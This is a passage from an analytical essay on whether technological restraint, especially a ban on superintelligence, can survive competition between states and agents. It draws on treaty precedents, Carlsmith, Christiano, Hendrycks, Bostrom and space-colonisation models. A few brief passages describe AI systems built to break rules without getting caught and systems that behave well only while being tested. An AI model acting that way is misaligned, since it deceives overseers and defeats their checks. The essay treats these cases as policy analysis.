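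CFCs were useful for cooling and making foam, but they gave nobody military power, and chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. A member that cheated could not dominate the others, and cheating left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. A year's delay in discovering a secret AGI project could do far more damage than the same delay in detecting CFC emissions.

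The nuclear regime restricts a technology that does confer military power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it and built bombs, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. The controls did not stop the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

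Pressure worked better on countries that depended on the United States. In the 1970s the United States got South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, partly by threatening to reconsider their alliance. South Korea could forgo its own bomb because the alliance was a substitute for one. Restraint is also easier to impose on nuclear programmes because they need large plants and scarce materials. A latecomer with a few bombs cannot overpower countries that have thousands, so the non-proliferation regime has survived four failures. A single failure would end a ban on a technology that gave its first user lasting control over everyone else.

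Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows how much one country may give up to change the behaviour of others. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Patrols, diplomacy and legal work accounted for only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest was business that Britain lost by giving up the slave trade and making its sugar colonies less competitive. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850. About 5,000 British people also died, mostly of disease.

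For decades, Britain's efforts to suppress the slave trade had little effect. Slavers could avoid capture by sailing under another country's flag, and ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s. The trade ended only after Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867 began to enforce their own bans, both under British coercion. Denmark had already banned the trade by its subjects from 1803, partly because officials expected Britain and France to do so soon and then put pressure on smaller countries.

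Selection in the sugar market thus worked against Britain, yet Britain remained the leading naval and industrial power. A steady loss of 1.8% of income would have set its economy back by about one year's growth, and its strength came mainly from ships and factories that did not need slaves. Britain could also withstand forty years of failure, because slave traders in Cuba could not use their profits to defeat the Royal Navy. A coalition against a militarily decisive technology would have neither advantage, because it would be giving up the main source of future power, and an outsider that held out for long enough could become too strong to coerce.

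### Proposals for AI

Campaigners have already drafted treaties to limit AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until developers could build such AI safely, possibly for decades.

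Under the draft, nobody could train a new AI model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat fewer than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models.

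The draft also bans research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that now needs 10^24 operations would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without monitoring. Research is harder to police than chips, although the draft suggests interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

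Members would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or chip-making equipment and could impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities if it had credible evidence that they were being used to pursue superintelligence. The draft forbids using such an attack to annex territory or change a government.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals will agree to stop, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

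Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and is hard to escape, since building a giant data centre deep underground would take years longer and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

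This plan requires much less restraint than the draft treaty. Countries would keep using AI in their armies and economies and would give up only attempts at dominance. A country that refused AI altogether would still fall behind economically, but its rivals might be unable to turn their lead into complete control.

Other plans start with middle powers such as France, Britain and the European Union. In one version, they would form a coalition open to every country and announce in advance which AI projects they would act against. They would then press the United States and China to put most advanced computing power under an international organisation, with each member able to help shut down a dangerous project. Middle powers have relatively little to lose by leaving a race they are not winning. They also have some leverage, because the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing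 machines is Dutch. But withholding new machines would not disable existing chips, and the United States might not believe its own allies would attack its data centres.

A country can impose a national ban without foreign agreement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) outlines a bill that would bar anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover AGI. The bill has not become law.

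The ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue. The bill makes it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but Congress cannot require other governments to cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States would therefore have to win China's cooperation quickly or slow Chinese development, and it would have less bargaining power after the ban.

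### How large the coalition must be

How large a coalition must be depends on how much damage one outsider can do. Each country that gives up CFCs reduces the harm to the ozone layer, so a coalition can accomplish a lot before everyone has joined. But if a single AGI project could give its owner control over all other countries, the coalition has to stop every actor capable of building AGI.

If ten outsiders each had a 2% chance per year of succeeding, the coalition would have less than a 2% chance of lasting 20 years without a breach. Scher and colleagues think that even if the United States and China both paused, the next closest developer would catch up in only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the pause on others. They expect the two countries together could persuade nearly everyone else to join.

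Economic size alone would not protect the coalition for long. A bloc with more than half of world output can outgrow the rest if it uses the technology, but this coalition restrains its own use. If it starts with 90% of world output and grows 3% a year, an outsider that starts with the other 10% and grows 30% a year overtakes it in less than ten years.

Sanctions also become weaker as the technology becomes more valuable. If sanctions reduced an outsider's income by a tenth but the technology raised its growth from 3% a year to 30%, the outsider would make up the loss in about five months. If the technology raised growth by only one percentage point, this would take more than ten years. A coalition against AI that greatly speeds up growth would have to withhold chips before an outsider had enough of them, because trade penalties imposed later would probably fail.

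### Who bears the cost

Britain paid for most of the campaign against the slave trade, and Kaufmann and Pape find that this depended on domestic politics. The abolitionists were mainly Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw the slave trade as part of a corrupt society they wanted to reform. Several times, a governing party that needed their support adopted their cause in return. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes similar evidence from a study of votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols, which found that members supported the patrols mainly out of moral principle.

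Kaufmann and Pape conclude that countries will hardly ever make sacrifices on this scale purely for foreigners. A ban on superintelligence would require less altruism if voters believed the technology could kill them too. But they would have to believe it strongly enough to accept a large loss of income, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the American and Chinese governments are not yet that convinced. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points to a gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that inspired the draft treaty. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but much less fully that a treaty is the best response or that governments must adopt one now.

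An AI ban would also burden countries unequally. The United States would give up its lead and much of the value of its investment in data centres, while a country with no AI industry would lose mainly the chance to benefit later. Payments could even out these losses, but the countries may not be able to settle on a stable division. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that gain 300 units by cooperating and can divide them by majority vote. If each gets 100, two of them can propose 110 for themselves and 80 for the third, and a new majority can overturn any division in the same way. Payments can also reward countries for making threats. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in exchange for freezing its plutonium programme, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

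Paying individuals is cheaper. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion annually, a small sum for a coalition of great powers. Some researchers, however, would want to build superintelligence for reasons other than money.

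### Whether enforcers must keep the technology

An enforcer can give up a technology if it has another way to coerce those who still use it. Britain, for example, freed its own slaves and used its navy to stop slave ships. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament but kept their weapons. Many other members saw this as unfair, and India gave it as a reason for refusing to sign.

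The draft AI treaty tries to avoid this by banning superintelligence for everyone. Members could still use existing AI and keep their AI chips under supervision, while outsiders could not have the chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues considered this an acceptable risk, but they warn that chips make it easier for a member to break out of the agreement quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could increase the warning time for a breakout to a decade or more, but it would also deprive everyone of useful AI and so make the ban harder to accept.

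The coalition would not need superintelligence to enforce its ban, because missile strikes and cyberattacks could stop an AI project that was still under construction. They might be useless against a country that had already built a superintelligence and used it to improve its defences. A coalition that exercises restraint therefore has to act early, when the evidence is weakest and the outsider has not yet harmed anyone.

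### Whether enforcement provokes war

Enforcement brought Britain into conflict with other states despite its overwhelming strength at sea. The patrols contributed to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and to a short war with Brazil in 1850. A dispute over searching ships helped to worsen relations with France. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this pushed Britain towards Russia and indirectly contributed to the Crimean War. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* treats the campaign as a reason to use force sparingly.

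Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. American and Israeli sabotage reportedly destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010 without starting a war. When Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

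The risk of such mistakes would be higher with AI, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspecting data centres to tell them apart, warning clearly what would trigger each kind of attack, and building large data centres away from cities. They expect cyberattacks to make missile strikes unnecessary in most cases. Training often fails for ordinary reasons, which would help hide sabotage, but a government might also blame a rival for an accidental failure.

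Members of the draft treaty would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind outsiders, and a nuclear-armed outsider could threaten to retaliate. The United States considered bombing North Korea's plutonium plant in 1994 but did not, partly because the North could have shelled Seoul. Force is therefore more useful against weak countries than against the countries most able to build AGI, which are the hardest to attack.

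### Whether the coalition becomes a dominant enforcer

A coalition that could stop any country from building AGI would be a dominant enforcer, at least for AI, so the restraint it imposed would not show that restraint can survive in a fully multipolar order. The coalition could still be much less powerful than a world government, since its members would remain independent and might disagree about everything else.

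The Montreal Protocol succeeded by making membership worth more than staying out. Its members could not have forced the United States or China to give up CFCs. Mutual sabotage would not require a dominant enforcer either, because several rivals could each block an attempt at dominance.

The draft AI treaty comes closer to creating a dominant enforcer. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, which could amend the agreement for all members without the others' consent. Together they could enforce the ban on everyone else, but neither could safely impose it on the other, so their own restraint would still depend on reciprocity. Surprise inspections would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still run its own intelligence effort and could threaten force. If one withdrew, the other would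 have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power or start building superintelligence itself.

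## Whether restrained values can compete after AGI

Some proposed bans on advanced AI would last only until developers could build it safely. If several powers then had AGI, they would still compete, and some of what they cared about might not survive. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. Competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness, so an actor that trades a little goodness for a little power is more likely to win. By goodness he meant such things as pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Enough competition might eliminate all of them as inefficient.

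Technological restraint is one part of a wider problem, in which actors give up power for things they value. A country does this when it refuses to build a certain weapon, but also when it uses every available technology and spends a fifth of its income on caring for old people.

### Who does the work and whose values it serves

Carlsmith thinks that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job, but that this need not make human values uncompetitive. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children are using the guard's labour to serve their own values. In the same way, AI could earn money and fight wars for people, who would decide what to do with the proceeds.

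Using AI to separate labour from values would help an actor that restrains itself in some other field. A country that refused to alter its children's genes could still have AI run its factories and defend its borders. A country that refuses AI cannot separate labour from values, because its own people have to do the work. It therefore falls behind to the extent that human labour falls behind AI labour.

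People would also have to stay in charge of the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they could lose control even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could also use their wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might have stopped them.

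Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. As an example of relative disempowerment, if the spending people control doubled while the economy grew 32-fold, their share would fall from 70% to about 4%. Everyone could be better off and still have little say in what the economy produced.

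The argument depends on competition removing anyone who holds back. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that let AI decide, and workers stop learning skills that AI will soon have. A government could make oversight compulsory for all its firms, but they would still be at a disadvantage against foreign firms. It could also tax AI profits and share out the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people prosperous, but they doubt that people without economic importance could defend it forever. Their doubt is plausible, although pensioners in many democracies have kept generous benefits long after they stopped working. Pensioners still have working relatives and a vote, and no state has yet had to choose whether to keep listening to a population it does not need.

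*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Institutions that decayed badly enough might no longer be able to supply the power, chips and investment this progress requires.

### Wasteful competition and weak values

Carlsmith separates two problems that writers often treat as one. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two powers each have 100 units of wealth and spend 30 on weapons that cancel out. If both spent 5, they would be just as safe and each have 25 more for other uses. Both want this, so an agreement can solve the problem if each can trust the other to keep it.

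In the second case, some values put their holders at a disadvantage even when nobody wastes anything. Carlsmith's main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A power that values weapons for their own sake gains nothing from a treaty that reduces them.

His conclusion that agreement cannot solve this second problem is slightly too strong. An agent that values growth would rather avoid a war that shrank it, so it might accept a bargain. But it would accept only terms that left it at least as large in the long run as fighting would, and those terms would probably give it most of what its rivals hoped to keep.

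### The strategy-stealing assumption

The claim that good values carry no such handicap goes back to Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The proof shows that the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan, and both players would be guaranteed to win, which is impossible.

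Christiano's version concerns AI whose aims conflict with people's. Under it, for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gives them a similar amount of "flexible influence". The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want. Suppose hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If people form 99 groups, each as large and capable as the AI, each group should do as well as the AI on average, and people should end up with 99% of the influence.

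Christiano considers the assumption a useful approximation rather than strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people care about the present as well as the future. If an AI had 1% of all resources and devoted all of them to the distant future, while people devoted only a tenth of theirs, the AI would have about 9% of the resources devoted to that future.

He expects this to be a one-time loss, but whether it is depends on how much people spend. Suppose people and the AI both earn 10% a year. If people put a tenth of their wealth in a fund and reinvest all its returns, the fund keeps pace with the AI. If they have no fund and spend a third of their returns every year, the AI overtakes them in about 150 years, despite starting with 1% of the wealth. Saving may not solve the problem for an actor that exercises restraint, because refusing the technology can lower the return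 on everything it invests.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they do not understand it. An AI that deferred to its users' judgement would repeat their mistakes. Christiano replied that the system he had in mind would draw on the judgement of even more capable AI about which resources were worth having. Such a system would help only people willing to rely on AI they cannot fully follow.

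### Which failures describe technological restraint

Carlsmith and Christiano describe many ways in which a rival could have an advantage that better values cannot copy. They apply to technological restraint to different degrees:

| Source of disadvantage | What the rival can do | Is this technological restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral constraints | Lie, steal or use methods that others forbid themselves | Yes, if the forbidden method is a technology |
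| Harmful means | Use a productive system that causes suffering or tyranny | Yes, if others give up the system for that reason |
| Fragile dependants | Threaten people with a plague that would not hurt machines | Only if people refuse technology that would make them less fragile |
| Caution | Act before anyone has studied the risks | Usually delay or safe use |
| Growth for its own sake | Reinvest everything and enjoy nothing | No, because the other side may use the same technology |
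| Easily spread values | Convert people with a simple, appealing ideology | No |

Moral constraints are the closest match. An actor that exercises restraint could copy its rival's strategy but chooses not to, so the assumption fails for that actor whenever the technology gives a real advantage and has no adequate substitute.

An actor that cares only about results can compete without compromising its values. Carlsmith compares a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. Restraint limits the means, so an actor can't postpone it until the competition is over. A state that fears a weapon might build it, win, and then destroy it, but by then it would have given up its restraint and run the risk it wanted to avoid.

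A minority can also gain from threats. Christiano imagines that 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% cannot copy the threat, since they have much more to lose. But he notes that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority.

How often these failures would occur depends on which rivals exist. Carlsmith concedes that he was free to choose any imaginable opponent, whereas real rivals may have scruples, dependants and fears of their own. Competitive strength also depends on the setting, as a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land.

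### Selection among AI systems

Even if no powerful person wants growth for its own sake, competition might produce AI systems that act as if they do. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they will differ in their goals and abilities, developers will base new versions on old ones, and customers will buy some more than others. Many generations of software could pass within one human generation, so the effects could appear quickly.

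The argument about restraint concerns the rules that companies give their AI. If one company tells its system never to break the law and another tells its system not to get caught, the second system can do everything the first can and more. It will therefore generally earn more, and other companies will copy it. If systems could eventually rewrite their own goals, Hendrycks expects the most successful to value their own spread above everything else, a result he calls "fitness convergence".

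Having more options is an advantage only if other people do not respond to them. Customers may prefer a system that cannot cheat them, although in Ao and Wu's model the benefits of that preference go mostly to cheats. Penalties can also cancel the advantage. Suppose breaking a law brings in £10 and has a 10% chance of being detected. If it is detected, the company loses the £10 and pays a fine. At fines below £90, a system willing to break the law earns more on average than one that always obeys it. At higher fines, the first system also obeys the law, out of self-interest, and the two earn the same.

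Selection against honesty then stops, but the less scrupulous system survives and will break the law again as soon as inspectors become careless. The penalty therefore protects restraint only while someone enforces it. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who gave a similar explanation for why thousands of generations of punishment have not rid humanity of aggression. Many aggressive people behave well when misbehaving would get them punished, so they still pass on their tendencies.

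### Bostrom's case for a singleton

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) made an earlier argument that only a worldwide authority can provide such enforcement. It imagines people who copy their minds into computers and then use specialised software to do their arithmetic, their talking and finally their deciding. Those who keep doing these things themselves lose ground to those who don't. This could eventually produce a wealthy, complex economy in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers are conscious but have no time for anything except dull work.

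Bostrom calls those who still enjoy life for its own sake "eudaemonic" agents. They might die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He considers even the second outcome a disaster, because others would use most of the universe's resources for nothing worthwhile. People who only want their own community to continue could reasonably disagree.

Bostrom sees two possible remedies. One is to prevent the dangerous types from appearing, which he thinks would fail or would require a society too rigid for anyone to want. The other is to change which types succeed, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising minds that keep their human qualities. But a country that did this alone would become less productive, and other countries would outgrow it. It might foresee this and drop the policy early. He concludes that only a singleton,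 with no outside competitors, could steer evolution.

Bostrom's conclusion is less demanding than it sounds, because he defines a singleton very broadly. His 2004 essay counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one, and Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, explains that even a moral code could be one if everyone followed it to get the better treatment its followers gave one another. A world of independent states that reliably enforced one shared rule might come close to qualifying. So the argument establishes that restraint needs effective worldwide coordination if a rival would otherwise exploit it, but not that one government or machine must be in charge.

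Whether a restrained policy can last also depends on how much it reduces productivity. Bostrom grants that a local power could keep a policy that did not reduce its productivity, and that a policy that reduced it very slightly might last for a long time. He does not claim to know that evolution will take either of the courses he describes.

### Whether competition produces good values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that hard competition destroys everything of value. In a December 2025 talk, he gave the example of plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

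Millidge also points out that human kindness came from competition. Groups whose members cooperated could defeat individuals who did not, and rules such as "do not steal" saved people from calculating when stealing would benefit them. A society of AI systems might develop similar rules for the same reasons. An AI stronger than any one rival would still need allies unless it was stronger than all its rivals combined.

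He lists conditions that could prevent this. AI systems may differ too much in power to need one another, or they may be able to work out the best moment for every betrayal and so have no use for simple moral rules. They could also merge. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to trust generals and tax collectors who had interests of their own. An AI could send copies of itself instead, so the largest AI might keep growing until it was the only one left.

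Critics reply that cooperation among AI systems need not include people. Companies already make agreements and protect their reputations, but hardly anyone would value a world with companies but no people. An AI that cooperates because doing so benefits it will stop when the benefit ends, whereas a friend values the friendship itself. Carlsmith argues more generally that when competition rewards only one of two different things, the two tend to stop occurring together, even if they used to. Human treatment of other animals supports the critics, since people cooperate on an enormous scale and have extended little of that cooperation to pigs.

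Millidge's argument is a better reason to expect cooperation to survive than to expect restraint to survive. A rule against theft helps a group work together, but refusing to use a technology helps only if the technology would harm the group. Frequency-dependent selection could still favour a few actors that exercise restraint. If nearly everyone depended on the same AI systems, a region with manual controls and paper records could keep working after an attack that disabled the others. This advantage would be greatest while such regions were rare, so restraint could persist in a minority without spreading.

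The economist Robin Hanson is more willing to accept whatever evolution brings. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which copied human minds multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. They work most of the time, but Hanson expects their lives to be worth living. Elsewhere he has argued that our distant descendants would have strange values even without AI. This argument gives us less reason to mind if restrained values lose, but it doesn't make them more likely to win. Christiano is similarly relaxed about future human generations, because he might have been in their position himself, but he is much less sure that AI deserves the same sympathy.

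Carlsmith also thinks a world of unlimited competition could be less bleak than it sounds. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent and keep learning, and if all sufficiently reflective minds are conscious, they would be conscious too. But nobody knows whether this is true, and he thinks the chance of a very bad result is too high to leave competition entirely unrestricted.

### The choice between control and competition

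Powers that want to protect restrained values can limit competition or accept its risks. Limits could include bans on creating agents whose only goal is to grow, or caps on how fast AI systems copy themselves and build up military force. Carlsmith finds such measures frightening, though he thinks the best futures probably need some of them. Whoever enforces the limits has to suppress new rivals before they become strong, and might suppress harmless ones to stay in power.

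A worldwide authority would also lack the corrections that competition provides. Bostrom notes that when one state adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants and offer an example to its reformers. If such an authority goes bad, there is no outside state to do these things. Hanson fears that a world government would slowly decay for the same reason.

Limits on competition must last as long as a dangerous rival could appear, so the risk that the authority enforcing them will turn tyrannical accumulates over time. If that risk were 1% per decade, the authority would have a 90% chance of avoiding tyranny for a century but only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand years. Unlimited competition can also cause permanent losses, since a power that has outgrown all the others may be impossible to remove. Neither course is therefore a safe default when the arguments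 are uncertain.

### What a middle course would need

An intermediate arrangement would have to limit only the competition that threatens restrained values. Bostrom thinks many agents without human qualities would be harmless and many highly useful, so society would need to control only those that take over the resources eudaemonic agents live on. Even powers with very different values could agree to stop an AI that pursued only growth, because all of them would lose to it. But such an AI would probably develop gradually from ordinary systems that companies reward for growth. A workable rule would have to cover things inspectors can measure, such as how much property an AI controls or how often it copies itself.

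Another possibility is to guarantee restraining communities a fixed share of wealth. Suppose that, within one country, people who use AI would see their wealth grow by 30% a year, and people who refuse it by 3%. To hold the refusing group's share at s, the country must transfer s(1 − s) × 27% of its total wealth to them each year. The second group then grows as fast as the first, but the whole country grows more slowly than a rival that makes no such transfer. If the two countries start out equal and growth compounds continuously, the results are:

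| Share guaranteed to those who refuse AI | Annual tax on the wealth of AI users | Country's growth rate | Country's share against its rival after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27% | 29.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 27.3% | 21% |

A single country could therefore protect a small restraining minority for decades without losing much ground to its rivals, which qualifies Bostrom's claim that a local power cannot do this. To protect a large minority, the country would need its rivals to accept a similar tax. Either way, the minority would depend on AI users to keep funding and defending it, much as the Amish depend on the United States.

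Rival powers would also need to check one another's AI. Millidge suggests that AI systems might be able to read one another's internal states directly, which would make deception much harder than it is among people. If that worked, the powers could confirm that one another's systems obeyed a shared rule without any of them needing authority over the rest. Otherwise, they would have to count chips and watch how the systems behaved, and Hendrycks warns that a capable system may behave well only while it is being tested.

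Finally, the members would need to be able to correct the rule without making it easy to abandon. If it expired on a fixed date, each power would have a reason to prepare for the race afterward. A rule that stayed in force until most members voted to change it would avoid this problem. To keep the enforcers from becoming rulers, the members could divide inspection and force among several powers and require more than one to approve any attack, though each extra approval would slow the response to a real breach.

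## Space colonies and rivals beyond reach

On a single planet, inspectors and soldiers can respond to a breach within days or weeks. If a colony 50 light-years from Earth starts building a forbidden technology, the news takes 50 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 100 years to reach the colony. By then, at 3% annual growth, the colony's economy would be 84 times as large as when it broke the rule. A government on Earth could enforce its rules only by stationing forces in every colony, and over a few generations those forces might become colonists themselves.

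Colonies so far apart would probably diverge in values, since a question and its answer would take a century. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, expects them to be very independent if travel and communication remain difficult, and to decide for themselves whether to fight their neighbours. But distance would also help a small colony resist absorption more easily than the kibbutzim could, because hardly any goods would be worth shipping between stars and few people could emigrate. Foreign ideas and designs could still reach it by radio.

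### Hanson's colonisation race

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled which colonists would end up at the frontier of a long expansion. He assumes that colonies are independent, that their values differ or can change, and that the first to arrive at an unoccupied star gets it. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nothing travels faster than light.

A colony spends s years at a star and then launches ships that travel x light-years at speed v. The expected number of new colonies it founds is:

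G = R(s) / (C·A)

R(s) is what the colony can spend on ships after s years, C is the cost of each ship, and A is the number of ships it must launch for one to survive the journey. The lineage advances at an average speed of x/(s + x/v), which leaves out the time a ship needs to stop.

The lineage at the front has the highest average speed it can sustain without dying out. If each colony founded two others on average (G = 2), some could launch ships a little earlier or send them a little farther, lose more of them, and still pull ahead. So at the front G falls to 1, meaning that on average only one of a colony's ships founds another colony, however many it launches.

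Colonists who spend their wealth on anything except ships take longer to save for a launch. Suppose each voyage covers 10 light-years at half the speed of light, and a colony that spends only on ships launches after 20 years, while one that also spends on comfort launches after 60. Their lineages then advance at a quarter and an eighth of the speed of light. The faster lineage reaches a star 1,000 light-years away after 4,000 years, and the slower one arrives 4,000 years later to find it occupied.

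Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, which represent resources that take too long to exploit. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up instead of building something lasting. Colonists with different values might settle the remaining resources later, but Hanson admits he did not carefully analyse such slower waves, or the possibility that colonies would coordinate. Hanson (2008) argues that which colonists prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

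### How much the race would cost

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that the race would waste much. Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act, but a civilisation that sent ships directly to distant galaxies would go through few. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a ship can safely travel, and more fuel does not help beyond that limit. Sandberg finds that reaching that speed would take a very small part of the resources within reach.

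If two groups start from the same place with the same technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, because it can match every ship its rival sends and make each one faster. A society whose restraint has slowed its growth would therefore start at a disadvantage, but it could recover if its rival made a mistake. In Sandberg's example, a rich group heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years going directly, but if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can build faster ships and arrive in 214. The rich group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars too.

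Waiting can make little difference in such a race. Over a billion light-years, an increase in speed of one millionth of the speed of light makes up for a delay of 1,000 years. A cautious civilisation could therefore spend centuries studying the risks if its ships kept improving. But if ships have already reached their top speed, each year of waiting puts it a year further behind a rival that has already left.

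Colonists could also race as hard as anyone and turn to other goals once nothing was left to claim. The instructions to switch goals would add almost nothing to a ship's mass. If they slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light-year over 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the gap could never become large. A society that refuses self-copying machines, or the AI needed to run them, could not use this plan.

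### Seizing the solar system

The first race would be for the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could far outgrow those that stayed behind. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that expanding into space could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, a leader eventually runs out of new technologies to discover, and the others catch up. If the leader has already claimed most of the solar system, the others will still have far less territory after they copy its technology.

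If a country grows at 3% a year for five years while a rival that started with equal output grows at 30%, the slower country ends up with 24% of their combined output. It might later catch up by copying, but if the two divide the solar system at that point in proportion to output, the slower country permanently gets only 24% of the solar system.

Davidson is unsure whether the division would be proportional. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others foresaw that a larger share would let it dominate them. It might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. Going first might also bring a large advantage. If solar-powered factories in space could double every month, a country that started six months before an equal rival would have 64 times as many. Even proportional shares would hurt a country whose restraint had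 made it small by the time of the division.

### Deudney's case against expansion

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make disasters on Earth more likely, although supporters often describe colonies as insurance against them. Independent worlds would have no common government and many ways to harm one another. A technology that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. Settlers who adapted to other environments, perhaps by altering their genes, might stop regarding people on Earth as their own kind. They could also develop technologies that Earth had banned. Deudney would rather use space for arms control and for studying Earth than for colonies.

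His warning is most persuasive for the solar system, where a weapon could reach its target in months or years. It relies heavily on comparisons with rivalry between states, since there are no colonies to study. His advice is also a form of technological restraint, and a country that followed it alone would leave the solar system's resources to its rivals.

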